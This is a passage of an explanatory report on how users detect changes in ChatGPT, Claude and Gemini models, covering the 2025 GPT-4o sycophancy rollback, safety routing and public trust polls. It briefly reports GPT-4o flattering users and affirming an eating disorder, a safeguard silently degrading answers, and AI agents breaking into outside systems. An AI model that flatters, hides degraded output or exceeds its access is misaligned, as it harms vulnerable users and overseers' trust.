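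These tests cannot show whether a model has become more dangerous. New hardware can trigger them as well as new training, and neither team measured the safety of the answers. Some methods also miss important changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test on whole texts usually detected a compressed copy of a smaller model only about 5% of the time, no more than its false alarm rate. It could also find differences between two honest hosts that ran the same model on different software.

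### Why one user rarely has enough data

People using an app can't see the probabilities or choose the least random setting. They also rarely repeat a question. If someone asks about a headache in March and a rash in April, the answers will differ whether or not the model has changed.

Comparing general features of the writing avoids repeating questions, but it takes far more text than one person has. Dima and colleagues compared older OpenAI models by features such as vocabulary, sentiment and how predictable the text was. In one test, with 22,000 invented reviews, news stories and tweets in each sample, they could tell two samples apart by predictability alone when the share of texts from the newer model differed by four percentage points, but not when it differed by one. A complete change of model is easier to detect, but they still used thousands of texts per sample to test for one, all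 written to a few standard prompts.

Suppose someone has five health conversations, the median among ChatGPT data donors who had any. The model recommended a doctor in all three conversations before a change and in neither of the two after it. There are ten ways to divide five conversations into groups of three and two, so chance alone would produce this split one time in ten. Even a complete reversal would therefore not be statistically significant at the 5% level, and this calculation assumes that all five questions were equally serious.

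With so many users, some will also see changes that never happened. If a million people each tested an unchanged model at the 5% significance threshold, about 50,000 would conclude that it had changed. Frequent posts saying that ChatGPT has got worse are therefore weak evidence that it has, particularly since people who notice nothing have no reason to post.

### The change that users did notice

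In April 2025, users noticed a change to GPT-4o within days. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had realized something was wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people had used the old model, the new one, the new one with a changed system prompt, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

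OpenAI did not actively announce the ChatGPT update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later said its release notes had contained too little information. Users noticed the change because ChatGPT had started praising almost any idea they typed in, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes.

Flattery can show in almost any reply, so evidence of it builds up quickly. If an update raised the share of replies with obvious flattery from 10% to 50%, the formula used earlier shows that a user would need about 17 replies from before the update and 17 from after it to detect the change. A regular user could collect that many in a few days. By contrast, telling apart the two invented models took about 200 answers from each, all to one kind of question.

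Judging the flattery also took no expertise, since anyone could type in a terrible business idea and see whether ChatGPT praised it. In a more serious test, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Replies like that are easy to share and need no explanation, so thousands of people could compare them, which makes up for how few each person has seen.

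We don't know what proportion of users noticed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a tiny minority could have produced many complaints. Many others may have enjoyed the praise. Before the release, OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, and their ratings and behaviour suggested they liked it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other tests generally looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of users' positive signals.

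## Routing between models during sensitive conversations

A company can also change which model answers a person without updating any model, by using a router, a program that picks a model for each message. The conversation looks continuous, but a request for a soup recipe and a question about chest pain two minutes later may go to different models.

### What a router does

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a group of models. According to the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it combined a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model that works through harder ones at length before answering, and a router that chooses between them. The router makes a new choice for each message, based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the request, the tools needed and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this".

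Reasoning models can take minutes to answer and cost more to run, so using one for a simple request like a soup recipe would be wasteful. According to the computer scientist Jiaxuan You in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), routing also lets a company keep using an older model for facts that don't change. A router can also improve safety by sending a message from someone in crisis to the model that handles crises best.

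The case for GPT-5's router was that many people never chose a model. Advice to pick a better one would have done little for them. Ethan Mollick, a professor with early access to GPT-5, wrote that a surprising number of people were "stuck on GPT-4o" and had never seen what AI could do, according to thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive*. Usage figures support this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that after the launch, use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

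The router also broke down for part of launch day, which Sam Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mollick found that GPT-5 treated one hard problem as easy about two-thirds of the time. At that rate, two people who sent the same prompt would get different treatment about 44% of the time (2 × 2/3 × 1/3).

OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as when users switch models, which answers they prefer and whether the answers are correct. The model that answers a given question can therefore change without a new release. Preference is a risky signal for sensitive questions, because people in the experiments on flattery preferred sycophantic answers.

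### The safety router of September 2025

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". According to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in the company's tests and were harder to manipulate.

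On 27 September, users discovered that another model was answering some of their messages. It appeared in technical data behind the chat window as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges and concluded that the router reacted to almost any emotional or personal remark, including harmless affection for the chatbot. This is weak evidence of how broad the routing was, because the exchanges came from one user who had given the chatbot a name and a persona, and Lex used another AI model to sort them.

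The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to what he called "strong reactions to 4o responses". He said OpenAI had started testing a safety router that might switch to a reasoning model or a specially designed GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He added that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would identify the active model when asked (Willison, 2025).

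OpenAI had disclosed the plan before users found the switch, but had not said when it would start or which model it would use. Turley's description was also much broader than "acute distress". As heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* points out, it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch.

On 3 October, OpenAI released the GPT-5 Instant update with the large reported safety gains and changed where it routed distress conversations. OpenAI said these would now go to Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to the router. The company considered Instant as good as the reasoning model on these questions, and faster. A month after the September announcement, a user who relied on it would have been wrong about which model handled these conversations.

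### What the screen showed

Accounts conflict on what users could see. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify people of the switch, which became obvious only if they asked. *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, described a screen that still displayed "GPT-4o" after the change. But *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, by another user, described replies labelled "GPT-5 used" on both the website and the mobile app, while the model picker still showed GPT-4o.

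In a thread started by Diana (2025), *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, participants gave different accounts of whether users could see that a reply had been rerouted. One quoted an OpenAI help article about a "Used GPT-5" note under rerouted replies. Another answered that the mobile app showed nothing, and that a desktop computer showed the information only when the pointer rested on a tiny icon.

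These accounts are mostly compatible. The picker showed the model the user had selected and the note showed which model had written a particular reply, so "GPT-4o" and "GPT-5" could both be on the screen. The note may also have appeared after the first complaints, or reached some devices later than others. The accounts make it reasonably clear that the picker kept showing the user's choice and that some users could see which model had replied by October, but they don't establish that the note was there on 27 September or that everyone had it.

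On 9 August, before it introduced the safety router, OpenAI announced that users could see which model had answered by hovering over the menu for regenerating a reply. But few people in acute distress are likely to look there.

### Who noticed, and what they concluded

Some heavy users of GPT-4o noticed the switch and protested, but nobody counted the people who had messages rerouted and didn't notice. The share of affected users who noticed could therefore be large or very small. OpenAI could count the affected users from its logs, but it would have to ask them whether they had noticed.

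Some of the complaints may not have been about routing. Diana scored GPT-4o's fiction on seven qualities and found that its total had fallen from 14 out of 14 to 4 in early October. Other participants blamed the router, but Diana reported the same decline among API users, and OpenAI had described the safety router as a ChatGPT feature. Diana also knew which passages were old and which were new when scoring them.

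People who noticed a switch often thought they had been given a worse model. One participant in Diana's thread said GPT-5 was less robust and its reasoning shallower. The new model may well have been worse for the fiction and companionship they wanted. The evidence on safety is mixed but mostly favors GPT-5. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-5 in the chat-window tests by Kirgis and colleagues, though CCDH had found the reverse through the API. Neither test covered "gpt-5-chat-safety", so its safety compared with GPT-4o is unknown. Users could detect a change of manner, but many didn't know whether the answers had become safer.

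The people who complained were also probably the ones who had not needed the protection. Suppose one message in 1,000 shows acute distress, and the router catches 90% of those messages but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 messages, it would switch 90 from people in distress and 999 from people who were not, so more than nine in ten switches would be false alarms. Even a router this accurate would switch many harmless messages like those Lex collected, so his examples don't show that the real router was failing to detect acute distress.

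### Protection and the right to refuse

Safety routing protects people who don't know that models differ. A person who is thinking about suicide can get a more careful answer without comparing system cards or choosing a model from a menu. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, accepts that OpenAI has a responsibility to vulnerable users, especially young people. A false alarm usually leads to one reply in an unwelcome tone, which is far less serious than missing a crisis that could end in death.

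Critics of the routing argue that adults had chosen a model, and many had paid for it. Nield reports that users could not turn the routing off. One user quoted there called the model picker "basically UI theater", meaning that the choice had no effect. In many complaints, users compared the routing to parental controls in a house without children. A sudden change in the chatbot's manner could also upset someone who was confiding in it.

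Users' complaint that they can't see the switch is separate from their complaint that they can't refuse it. *Complaints about secretly switching models* accepts the use of GPT-5 but asks for users to be told when it is answering. A clear label on every device would have met that demand without weakening the protection that switching provides. A right to refuse is harder to reconcile with that protection, because the people most attached to a model may include those it harms most.

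OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to reasoning models on 11 December 2025. Its stated aim was "to maximize choice", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI also had commercial reasons. The Decoder cites a source who said that slow reasoning answers had reduced the number of daily users, and notes that those answers cost OpenAI more.

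Both outlets point out that the change ended the routing of distressed users' conversations to better-suited models. OpenAI defended the change by saying that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, did better on safety tests. The loss was probably smaller than the outlets implied, since OpenAI had already said in October that it would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

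### Asking the chatbot which model it is

Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but its answer may be wrong. The OpenAI help article quoted in Diana's thread warns that a model's references to itself "can be mistaken or generic" and tells users to rely on the note under the reply instead.

A model produces its own name like any other text, by predicting likely words. It cannot look up which system is running unless the company supplies that information, for example in the system prompt. Its training text may contain many names of older models and competitors. After a switch, the new model may repeat the name of the model the user picked if that name is still in the system prompt.

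When a chatbot switches models message by message, even a truthful answer to "Which model are you?" can mislead the user. If GPT-5 answers a message about self-harm and the user then asks that question, it may go back to GPT-4o, which correctly names itself. The user would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o had written the earlier reply. The opposite mistake is also possible, because Lex found that questions about the chatbot's own nature could trigger a switch. GPT-5 might then truthfully name itself even though GPT-4o had written the earlier replies.

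A model's statements about itself can still be useful when there are many to compare, as they were when Vasilyev asked Claude about its knowledge cutoff every day, but there is no pattern to check in a single reply.

### Smaller models at the usage limit

Usage limits can move a person to another model regardless of what they are discussing. In May 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4.1 mini the fallback for free users who had reached their GPT-4o limit, and mini variants of GPT-5 replaced it in August. Someone could describe a headache to the main model and then mention a stiff neck to the smaller one. In the donated ChatGPT histories, GPT-5-mini had the highest share of high-risk conversations, though the switch may not have been the cause.

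This kind of fallback can work against safety routing, because a usage limit moves people to a cheaper model, whereas a distress router is meant to move them to a more suitable one. OpenAI's October 2025 notice did not specify which model would answer a distressed free user who had reached the limit.

Paying subscribers did not always control which model answered them. From March 2026, those who reached their usage limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking were switched to GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select themselves. Administrators of workplace accounts could also set automatically routed reasoning requests to go to a "Thinking mini" model, according to OpenAI.

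By late 2026, free and Go users of ChatGPT had unlimited everyday text chats. They used the smallest model from the start, so they no longer switched to a smaller one partway through a text conversation. OpenAI made a similar change to voice chats in September 2026. According to OpenAI, Plus and Pro subscribers no longer switched to a mini voice model when they reached their limit, while Go subscribers used the mini model throughout.

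### What the products display in late 2026

Of the three main products, Claude shows users most clearly which model is answering. Automated checks examine every request to Anthropic's Claude Fable models and may pass it to an older Opus model if it concerns cyberattacks, certain biology research or some kinds of AI development. The user then sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The model picker also switches to Opus and stays there, so it matches the model in use. Users can instead choose to have the conversation pause.

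These checks mainly protect other people from misuse of the model, and emotional distress is not a listed trigger. Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results can stay with Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A person with a sensitive health question should therefore rarely see a switching notice.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, a safeguard could alter or degrade answers to some AI-development requests without the user's knowledge. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible after researchers protested that it could distort their work. Anthropic warned that visible safeguards may be easier to work around and may flag more legitimate requests. Workarounds are less of a concern when routing conversations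 about distress, because the person is seldom trying to misuse the model.

Google limits how much computing each person can use in Gemini. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the person reaches a weekly limit, and long chats and the Pro model use it up faster, according to Google. In 2025, Google told users who reached one model's limit that they could switch to another, according to 9to5Google's *What are the Gemini app’s free, AI Pro, and AI Ultra limits*. Some users have since reported that Gemini switches to the lighter Flash model even when they have selected Pro, according to Android Authority, but those reports don't show how often this happens or why. The menu can be misleading even without a switch. 9to5Google's *Google separates, raises Gemini 3 ‘Thinking’ and ‘Pro’ usage limits* lists "Fast" and "Thinking" as separate choices, but both ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

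When a subscriber reaches a limit on a Thinking or Pro model, ChatGPT shows when the allowance resets, if that information is available. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* does not describe a label naming the model behind each answer, or any routing to a different model when a user is in distress. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5, from earlier in 2026, said ChatGPT might not show a switch from Instant to Thinking when the reasoning was brief.

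OpenAI also has ways to handle distress without switching models. In May 2026, it described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation when there is a serious safety concern. Two people could therefore send the same message to the same model and get different answers because of what one of them had written before, and a label with the model's name would not reveal this.

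OpenAI's pages gave different names for the free ChatGPT model in late October 2026. The *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October named GPT-6 Luna, with the rollout to free users starting the next day, while the help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna. One page may have been out of date, but a free user who had read both would not have known which model was answering.

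## What the public believes about which AI is safer

A person who can't tell which model wrote an answer may still have a firm opinion of the company that made the model. Pollsters often measure such opinions, but they rarely ask whether a chatbot is safe for the person using it. Rankings also depend on the question, so a chatbot that comes first for satisfaction may come last of five for accuracy.

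### Satisfied users

In autumn 2026, about three in five Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, according to Hale (2026) in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that they thought far worse of tobacco and gambling firms. These figures describe the AI industry as a whole, so they can't help someone choose between ChatGPT and Gemini.

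YouGov compares AI tools by how satisfied their users are. It asks only current and former users of a tool, then subtracts the percentage who are unhappy with it from the percentage who are happy, as Insurance Business' *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?* explains. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports that Claude scored 56.2 in the UK, ahead of Gemini (46.5), ChatGPT (46.0) and Copilot (37.2). YouGov collected the answers from March to July 2026. Claude also came first in YouGov's US figures, with 59.3, according to Insurance Business' *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with*.

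The American Customer Satisfaction Index got a different order when it surveyed 2,711 people in March 2026. Gemini came first with 76 out of 100, followed by Copilot with 74, and Claude and ChatGPT with 73 each, according to *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey* (McIntyre, 2026). Only five points separated Gemini from Grok, so small differences in method could easily change the order.

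People who dislike a chatbot tend to stop using it, which makes its remaining users look very satisfied. ChatGPT's UK score was 63.7 points higher among current users than among former ones. YouGov reduces this problem by including former users, but it can't correct for who tried the product. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that in February 2026, 44% of US adults said they ever used ChatGPT and 6% said they used Claude. People who seek out a less famous chatbot may want different things from it.

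Satisfaction would be better evidence of safety if users checked the answers. The security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 adults in the US and UK for its *AI chatbots* (2026). Of the chatbot users, 29.9% said they regularly checked answers and 35.5% said they rarely or never did. Almost half (47.3%) said they didn't question a response further if it sounded right. F-Secure sells protection against online threats, so it gains if readers worry about chatbots. It also concludes that people check no more carefully when the subject is sensitive, but its published figures break checking down by how widely people use AI, not by subject.

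### Trust in a company and trust in its product

The most detailed American figures on trust come from the polling company Morning Consult, which asks people how much they trust a brand "to do the right thing". They can answer a lot, some, not much, not at all or "don't know / no opinion". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results for March and April 2026. In the table below, the first column combines "a lot" and "some", the second combines "not much" and "not at all", and the last excludes people with no opinion.

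| Brand | Trust | Distrust | Don't know | Trust, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 20% | 12% | 68% | 63% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |

In the first column, fewer than half as many people trust Anthropic as trust Gemini, mainly because few people know enough about Anthropic to answer. In the last column, which covers only people with an opinion, Anthropic comes third and OpenAI falls to fifth. That column has its own weakness, because the quarter of Americans with a view on Anthropic probably follow AI more closely than the rest. Anthropic also came 15th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a reputation ranking of the most visible US brands (Axios, 2026), so a company can rank high for reputation while most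 adults have no opinion of it.

People may also distrust a company but trust its product. OpenAI's net trust (trust minus distrust) was about 9 points, while ChatGPT's was 18. This could be because people distrust OpenAI for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's answers. When Morning Consult asked about AI companies in general, 38% of adults agreed that their products threatened jobs and 29% that they wasted resources such as electricity and water. Someone could hold both views and still have good reason to trust ChatGPT's advice about ibuprofen.

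YouGov measures the perceived quality of answers more directly by asking people which AI tools they think give "accurate or inaccurate information". Among at least 6,740 British AI users, ChatGPT had a net score of 7.3, Gemini 5.6, Copilot 3.6, Amazon's Alexa 3.4 and Claude 1.9, according to YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026). Americans also ranked ChatGPT and Gemini in the top two for accuracy, with Claude third, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*.

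Much of Claude's deficit in Britain arises because few people have heard of it. Only 36.6% of the British AI users had, compared with 92.7% for ChatGPT. The gap halves among people who had heard of each product, with Claude scoring 5.2 and ChatGPT about 7.9. A net score also doesn't show how many people had no view. ChatGPT would get 7.3 if 10% called it accurate and 2.7% called it inaccurate, or if 45% and 37.7% did.

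Accuracy is only part of safety, because a chatbot can state every fact correctly and still fail to tell someone with chest pain to get help. None of these pollsters asked people which chatbot would be safer to consult about a symptom, a debt or suicidal thoughts.

### What people count as a risk

People who trust chatbots more do not always see them as less dangerous. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, surveyed 123 US chatbot users in December 2024, before their experiment on searching for faults. They asked how much people trusted chatbots, how fair they thought the answers were, and how likely they thought chatbots were to produce harmful stereotypes, threats, misinformation and other bad outputs. Using a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, they found three groups.

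| Group | Perceived risk | Trust | Perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant Skeptics | High | Low | Low |
| Cautious Trusters | Medium | High | High |
| Confident Adopters | Low | High | High |

A poll on trust alone would group Cautious Trusters with Confident Adopters, although Cautious Trusters see more danger. Frequent users were more likely to be Confident Adopters, and infrequent users were more likely to be Hesitant Skeptics. Using chatbots may make people more trusting, or trusting people may use them more, and a single survey can't show which. The survey included only 123 people, so the groups are tentative. Its questions were about chatbots in general, so the answers don't show whether someone would be a skeptic about Grok and an adopter of Claude.

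Complaints on Reddit differ between products. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025. An AI model sorted the problems users described into the seven categories of a US government framework for AI risk. Complaints about validity and reliability, such as wrong answers, were the most common overall. Among the other categories, users associated GPT more with safety and fairness problems, Gemini with privacy problems, and Claude with security problems.

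The complaints do not show that GPT is the least safe of the three. Suppose one chatbot draws 1,000 complaints, 50 of them about safety, and another draws 100, with 10 about safety. The first has five times as many safety complaints, but they make up 5% of its total, compared with 10% for the second. A user would need to know the number of unsafe answers per thousand conversations, which neither the count nor the share provides. Users also can't report failures they don't notice, and the experiments described earlier suggest that they miss many.

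### Trust beside test results

In 2025, the British consumer group Which? both tested AI tools and surveyed the public about them, allowing a rare comparison between what people believe and how the tools perform. It asked each of six tools 40 questions on subjects including personal finance, law, health and diet, consumer rights and travel. Experts rated the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and Which? combined the ratings into a score out of 100. In its September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults, about half trusted what AI search tools told them to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, according to The Independent.

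Perplexity scored highest with 71, followed by Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) with 70, according to National Technology News' *Which? research finds AI tools giving ‘inaccurate and risky advice’*. The table below lists the four other tools with three measures of what people think or do. The second column shows how many users in the Which? survey trusted the tool a fair amount or a lot. The last two columns show the American figures from Pew and Morning Consult.

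| Product | Which? test score | Trust among UK users | US adults who use it | US net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69 | 70–72% | 24% | 23 |
| Copilot | 68 | 70–72% | 17% | 21 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 70–72% | 44% | 18 |
| Meta AI | 55 | 60% | 14% | 8 |

One way to measure agreement between two rankings is to take every possible pair of products and count how often both rankings put the same one ahead. A standard score, Kendall's tau, is

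τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. Four products make six pairs.

Ranking the four products by number of users gives the same order as the test for four of the six pairs and the opposite order for two (Kendall's τ = 0.33). Two random rankings would match at least that well 37.5% of the time. Both disagreements involve ChatGPT, which has by far the most users but came third on the test. Ranking the products by British users' trust gives the same order as the test for the three pairs that include Meta AI. Trust in the other three products is too similar to rank them, although their test scores differ by up to five points.

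American net trust ranks the four products in the same order as the test, agreeing on all six pairs, so τ is 1. A random ranking would match the test's order one time in 24. But the match depends on which products are in the table. Perplexity had the best test score, but its net trust was about 8 points, tied with Meta AI's. Adding it creates three disagreements and a tie, which lowers τ to 0.3. The test also used British consumer questions in 2025, while the trust figures were collected from Americans the following spring, when the products may have been running different models.

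Some of the test scores are also too close to rank the models. If experts had marked each of 40 answers right or wrong, a score in the sixties would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The comparison is more precise than that because the experts gave graded marks and every model got the same questions, but Gemini's one-point lead over Copilot is still too small to show that it is better. The most reliable result is that Meta AI did worst and its users trusted it least. Even this may not show that people recognise bad answers, because some of the distrust could come from what they already think of Facebook. Meta AI was the only brand on which most Americans who don't use AI had an opinion, and Laughlin suggests that Facebook's prominence explains this.

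### A different test, a different verdict

Which? designed its score to measure more than safety, so a clear, useful answer could earn marks that made up for a missing warning. According to DIGIT, Google's Gemini models scored higher than Perplexity on ethical responsibility, which is probably the criterion closest to safety. Perplexity led on the other four. The overall score would therefore contradict a person's belief that Gemini was better than Perplexity, even though the ethical responsibility score supports it.

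The choice of test matters even more when Claude is included. In Contreras's tests with provocative prompts, Anthropic's best model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and both scored higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Americans' net trust is in the reverse order, with 23 points for Gemini, 18 for ChatGPT and 8 for Anthropic. The two rankings disagree on all three pairs, so τ is −1. If the trust ranking counts only people with an opinion and uses the figure for OpenAI instead of ChatGPT, as in the earlier table, Anthropic moves above OpenAI and the rankings agree on one of the three pairs.

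The same trust survey can thus agree perfectly with one test and disagree completely with another. Neither result is strong evidence on its own, since each covers only three or four products and the gaps between Contreras's leading models could be due to chance. But together they show that any claim that the public is right or wrong about which AI is safer must specify the products, the task and the test.

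### Whether reputations outlast updates

An accurate reputation can also be wrong a year later. A model's safety can change a great deal between versions, or even under the same name, so an old opinion stays useful only if people update it.

In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) tracked opinion across AI releases using 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. They had AI models find each mention of a company or model, and classified posts that mentioned only one as positive, neutral or negative. About 70% of the mentions named only a company or a product family, such as Claude, without saying which version. An opinion about "Claude" can carry over to a new model when Anthropic releases one. The posts came from forums devoted to AI, where people presumably know more about versions than the average user does.

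The reputations of AI companies changed slowly. From late 2023 to late 2025, the positive share of posts about Anthropic rose from roughly 20% to 35%, and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. Single releases usually made less difference. On average, the positive share rose by 3.0 percentage points and the negative share fell by 4.4 around an Anthropic release, while the changes around OpenAI releases were under one point. But the negative share for DeepSeek rose by 16 points around the release of its R1 model, when users praised the engineering but complained about censorship, access and reliability.

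Opinion of OpenAI on Reddit fell when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, then recovered around the release of GPT-5.1. In the health conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella analysed, the high-risk share changed little between GPT-4o and GPT-5, then rose with GPT-5.1. Opinion therefore improved at about the time when measured risk got worse, which shows that a recovering reputation need not mean safer answers. This is a single case, and only a suggestive one, because the two groups of people were very different and the Reddit users were mostly not discussing medical advice.

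Habits may be another sign that expectations persist. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 people between April 2023 and May 2024. Most people settled into a few ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions, and they reused early phrases 5 to 50 times more often than would otherwise be expected. But when 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again. People can evidently revise some expectations when they know the model is new. These users knew because they had to open a separate page for GPT-4, but a silent update would give users no such signal. The study also measured only wording, which may change without any change in beliefs about safety.

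### Opinion after scandals and break-ins

Repeated polls could show whether opinion follows events. Morning Consult found that net trust in Gemini rose by 6 points between April 2025 and April 2026 and net trust in Anthropic rose by 1.4, while OpenAI's fell by 2.2 and xAI's by 5.5. It surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. Sampling error could easily explain the changes for Anthropic and OpenAI, even if 5,000 people were surveyed about each company in both months. The fall for xAI is probably real, even if only 700 people were surveyed each time.

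YouGov's shorter British series is harder to interpret. The share of AI users who preferred ChatGPT to other tools fell from 35.8% in March 2026 to 30.7% in July, while Gemini's share rose from 7.0% to 11.4%. But YouGov may have asked little more than 100 people in March, in which case the standard error of ChatGPT's figure for that month would be nearly five points, about as large as the fall. YouGov also notes that Google was advertising Gemini heavily at the time, which could make it more popular without making it safer.

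xAI's chatbot, Grok, suggests that scandals can damage a reputation. After controversies over deepfakes and allegations of racist and antisemitic content, its impression score in Britain (positive minus negative feelings) was −22.4, compared with an average of −1.2 for AI brands, according to YouGov's *Have Grok's controversies left it trailing behind other AI brands*. ChatGPT has also had its share of controversy but scored 10.7 among people who knew it, well above the average brand, in YouGov's *As OpenAI reportedly prepares an IPO*. Neither comparison includes a score from before the controversies, so Grok may have been unpopular already, perhaps because of its owner.

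OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into outside systems. When YouGov asked Britons who should be held most accountable for such incidents, 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, and 14% said they didn't know. In September, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked whether people were confident that AI companies could "control their models" and stop people from using them to hack confidential data. Both questions were about AI companies as a group, as was an earlier survey of 5,697 British adults, YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies that create* (2025). Morning Consult asks about OpenAI and Anthropic by name, but its published series ends in April 2026, before the disclosures. These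 polls therefore can't show whether people came to trust either company less than its rivals.

Users who didn't change their minds could have been right. An agent breaking into another company's computers is a serious failure of control, but it is weak evidence of how well the developer's chatbot answers a question about debt.

Politics can also change a company's reputation. According to Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Both groups have access to the same models. They may use them for different things, but a difference in the safety of the answers probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

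An AI product's reputation for safety could plausibly outlast the version it was based on, because people mostly talk about brands and their opinions of companies take years to change. Nobody has measured this. Doing so would require polling people regularly about named products and running the same safety test on those products through the chat window after every major update.

### Beliefs about privacy

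A chatbot can also harm users by exposing what they typed. DuckDuckGo surveyed nearly 2,000 US adults for *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026). Among those who used AI, 32% had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. The figure was 43% for parents and 25% for users with no children at home.

Many people did not know what could happen to those conversations. In total, 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% realised that law enforcement can subpoena chats (demand them through a legal order). Overall, 43% knew none of the six facts that DuckDuckGo asked about, and among people who described themselves as active AI users, a third knew none.

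DuckDuckGo sells a rival service, Duck.ai, which it promotes as private, so it benefits if people conclude that other chatbots are not. It also judged people's knowledge against its own summary of the industry's policies. According to that summary, most AI chat services train on conversations unless the user opts out, link the conversations to a user profile and may share them with law enforcement. However, the survey may understate ignorance, because DuckDuckGo asked people whether they already knew each fact, and some will say yes to avoid looking uninformed.

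A person choosing between chatbots would most need to know which services train on conversations by default. The summary says only that "most" do, and DuckDuckGo did not test whether people could say which. A user who believes that their chats are not used for training could be right about one product and wrong about another, or right only because they had changed a setting. Reddit users associated Gemini with privacy problems more than they did GPT or Claude, but Li and colleagues counted complaints and did not compare the companies' terms. Someone about to ask about a pregnancy or an unpaid debt would have to check the policy and settings for the product and plan they use.

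## Whether labels, ratings and disclosure help people choose

Few people will check a company's privacy terms before asking a chatbot about a pregnancy or a debt, and even fewer will look up its safety tests. Reading an on-screen warning, an independent rating or a notice that the model has changed would take much less effort. Researchers have mostly tested whether such aids change how much people trust an AI. Whether people end up with a safer chatbot or make a better decision matters more, but is harder to measure.

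### Warnings on the screen

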